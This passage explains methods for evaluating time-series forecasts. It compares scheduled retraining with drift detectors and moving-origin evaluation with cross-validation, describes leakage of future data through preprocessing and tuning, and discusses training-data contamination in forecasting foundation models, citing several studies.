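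The detector reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecast errors were lower than with monthly retraining for seven series, higher for eight and equal for one. On average, they were 0.8% higher, entirely because of a 19.2% increase for one series, the memory use of a machine with short, sudden changes. The detector pauses after each detection to collect new data, which probably caused it to miss later changes on that machine. The test period lasted only about seven months, so even the monthly schedule involved few retrainings.

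Fixed schedules did better in a larger set of simulations. *When to Retrain* (2026) studied classification models, which sort observations into categories, with a limited number of retrainings. After a single abrupt, lasting change, accuracy was 70% with a fixed schedule and 61% with a drift detector. After a single gradual, lasting change, it was 71% with the schedule and 55% with the detector. When the data kept switching between patterns, the detector was slightly better, at 58% compared with 56%. These classification results do not translate directly into forecast errors.

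Forecasters often retrain their models on a simple schedule. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), for example, retrains its models every month on two of its datasets, using the latest month to check the settings and all earlier data for training.

### Moving the origin or cross-validating

To compare retraining schedules, a researcher must estimate how accurate each will be on future data. The forecasting loop does this by moving the origin forward, so every test observation comes after the data used for estimation. The usual method elsewhere in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. With five folds, the researcher divides the data into five parts, either at random or in consecutive blocks, and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. With consecutive blocks, the model that predicts the first block is trained entirely on later data.

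Cross-validation uses more of a short record than a moving origin does. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) explains that five-fold cross-validation tests on every observation and always trains on 80% of the data. A moving origin that starts halfway through the record tests on only half the observations, and it trains on an average of about 75% of the data with an expanding window or 50% with a rolling one.

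The drawback of cross-validation appears when the data change over time. In this example, a forecaster has 100 observations with a noise variance of 1 and predicts observation 101 with their average. The table compares the true expected squared error with each method's average estimate of it.

| | Constant mean | Drift of 0.01 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation, random folds | 1.01 | 1.10 |
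| Moving origin, starting at observation 50 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| True expected error for observation 101 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

When a series drifts upward, cross-validation is too optimistic because it predicts most observations using both earlier and later data, which a real forecaster would not have. The lower past values then partly offset the higher future ones. Moving-origin evaluation is also too optimistic here, because the expanding average lags further behind the series as the sample grows. With a rolling window of fixed length, the lag would be the same at every origin and the error estimate would be right on average.

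Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven methods of estimating accuracy on 62 real series. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then retrained the model on all of that data and measured its actual error on the last 30%. Ordinary cross-validation came closest to the actual error on average for the 31 series that were covariance stationary, but it was one of the worst methods for the 31 that were not.

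The best method for the non-stationary series was to test on the data just after the training data, either once at the end or at several randomly chosen dates. Moving the origin steadily forward was less accurate than testing repeatedly at random dates, which suggests that preserving time order is not enough by itself. Cross-validation usually underestimated the error, while methods that preserve time order usually overestimated it.

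In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) found the same reversal in simulations with slowly changing coefficients. Cross-validation gave the best error estimates when the coefficients were constant, but often the worst once they changed, even by fairly small amounts. On daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015, the difference between the two kinds of method was about 10% of the estimated error, which is larger than most of the gains from choosing a better window in Clark and McCracken's applications.

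*Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction* (Doll, Liesch and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using 100 German wells, half with stationary levels and half without. Cross-validation with consecutive blocks predicted later accuracy best, and a single test period at the end gave the most uncertain estimates. The neural networks predicted groundwater from weather alone, without past groundwater levels. A well's average level can change while its response to rain stays the same, and in that case later data are still useful for learning the response. A single test period may also be unusually dry. A test for stationary levels therefore does not answer the relevant question of whether the relationship between weather and groundwater has changed.

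### Leaks from the future

Moving the forecast origin keeps future data out of training only if every step is limited to data up to that origin. A common mistake is to prepare the whole series before splitting it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists smoothing, normalising and decomposing a series into components as steps that can leak later data into the training set.

Smoothing can make even random noise look predictable. Suppose a researcher averages each month's value with those of the months before and after it, and gives the model both the original and the smoothed data. The smoothed value for March includes April's value, so the model can calculate April exactly, as three times the smoothed March value minus the original values for February and March.

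More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that a popular way of separating fast and slow movements in a series uses future values at every date. *VMDNet* (2025) describes decomposing the entire series before training as common in electricity demand forecasting. The forecaster can avoid the leak by repeating the decomposition at each forecast origin with only the data available by then.

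Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a related leak. A neural network learns from short sequences of past values, each paired with the value that follows. If the researcher builds these sequences before splitting the data, some straddle the boundary between training and test data. With ten-fold cross-validation, this lowered the apparent RMSE by 3.7% in the basic design and by up to 20.5% at the longest horizon. With a chronological split, the reduction was below 5%. They tested one small network on one daily temperature series, and some results varied a lot between runs.

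Choosing a model's settings with test data is another leak, and it may be more serious than normalising the data before splitting it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured both on 2,047 datasets without a time dimension. Selecting models by their test results inflated the AUC, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.040 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1). Normalising before the split posed much less risk. According to the study, the order of importance may differ for data collected over time.

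A forecaster can avoid both leaks by repeating every step for each training window. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of COVID-19 in Ontario, does this with twelve expanding training windows, each followed by a 12-week test block. It prepares the data, builds the predictors and chooses the settings using only data from before each block. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) notes that choosing settings again at every origin may take too much computing. Choosing them once, on data from before the first origin, takes less computing and still avoids leaks, but the settings may become out of date.

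Zanotti took many settings from winning competition entries, and the entrants had probably tuned those settings on data that overlap the test year. This could make all the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, but it should affect the comparison between retraining intervals much less.

### Models trained before the test begins

Some newer forecasting models are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast new series without being re-estimated. For these models, moving the origin does not guarantee an out-of-sample test. A researcher may set the origin in 2012 and give the model only earlier data, but its training data may have included values from 2013 or a related series, such as rainfall at a nearby weather station.

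*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) therefore calls for test periods that begin after all the training data end. Such tests are slow. *fev-bench* (2025) points out that researchers who submit forecasts before the outcomes exist may have to wait months to score them.

Comparing old and new test periods does not measure the size of the leak either, because the periods may differ in difficulty. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared the model Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not, over the same years. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that the advantage from having seen a gauge's record was at most about 5% of the model's loss. That limit applies to one family of models and one kind of data.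 They also cite an earlier experiment in which training a small model on related series from the test period changed its error by about 12% on average.
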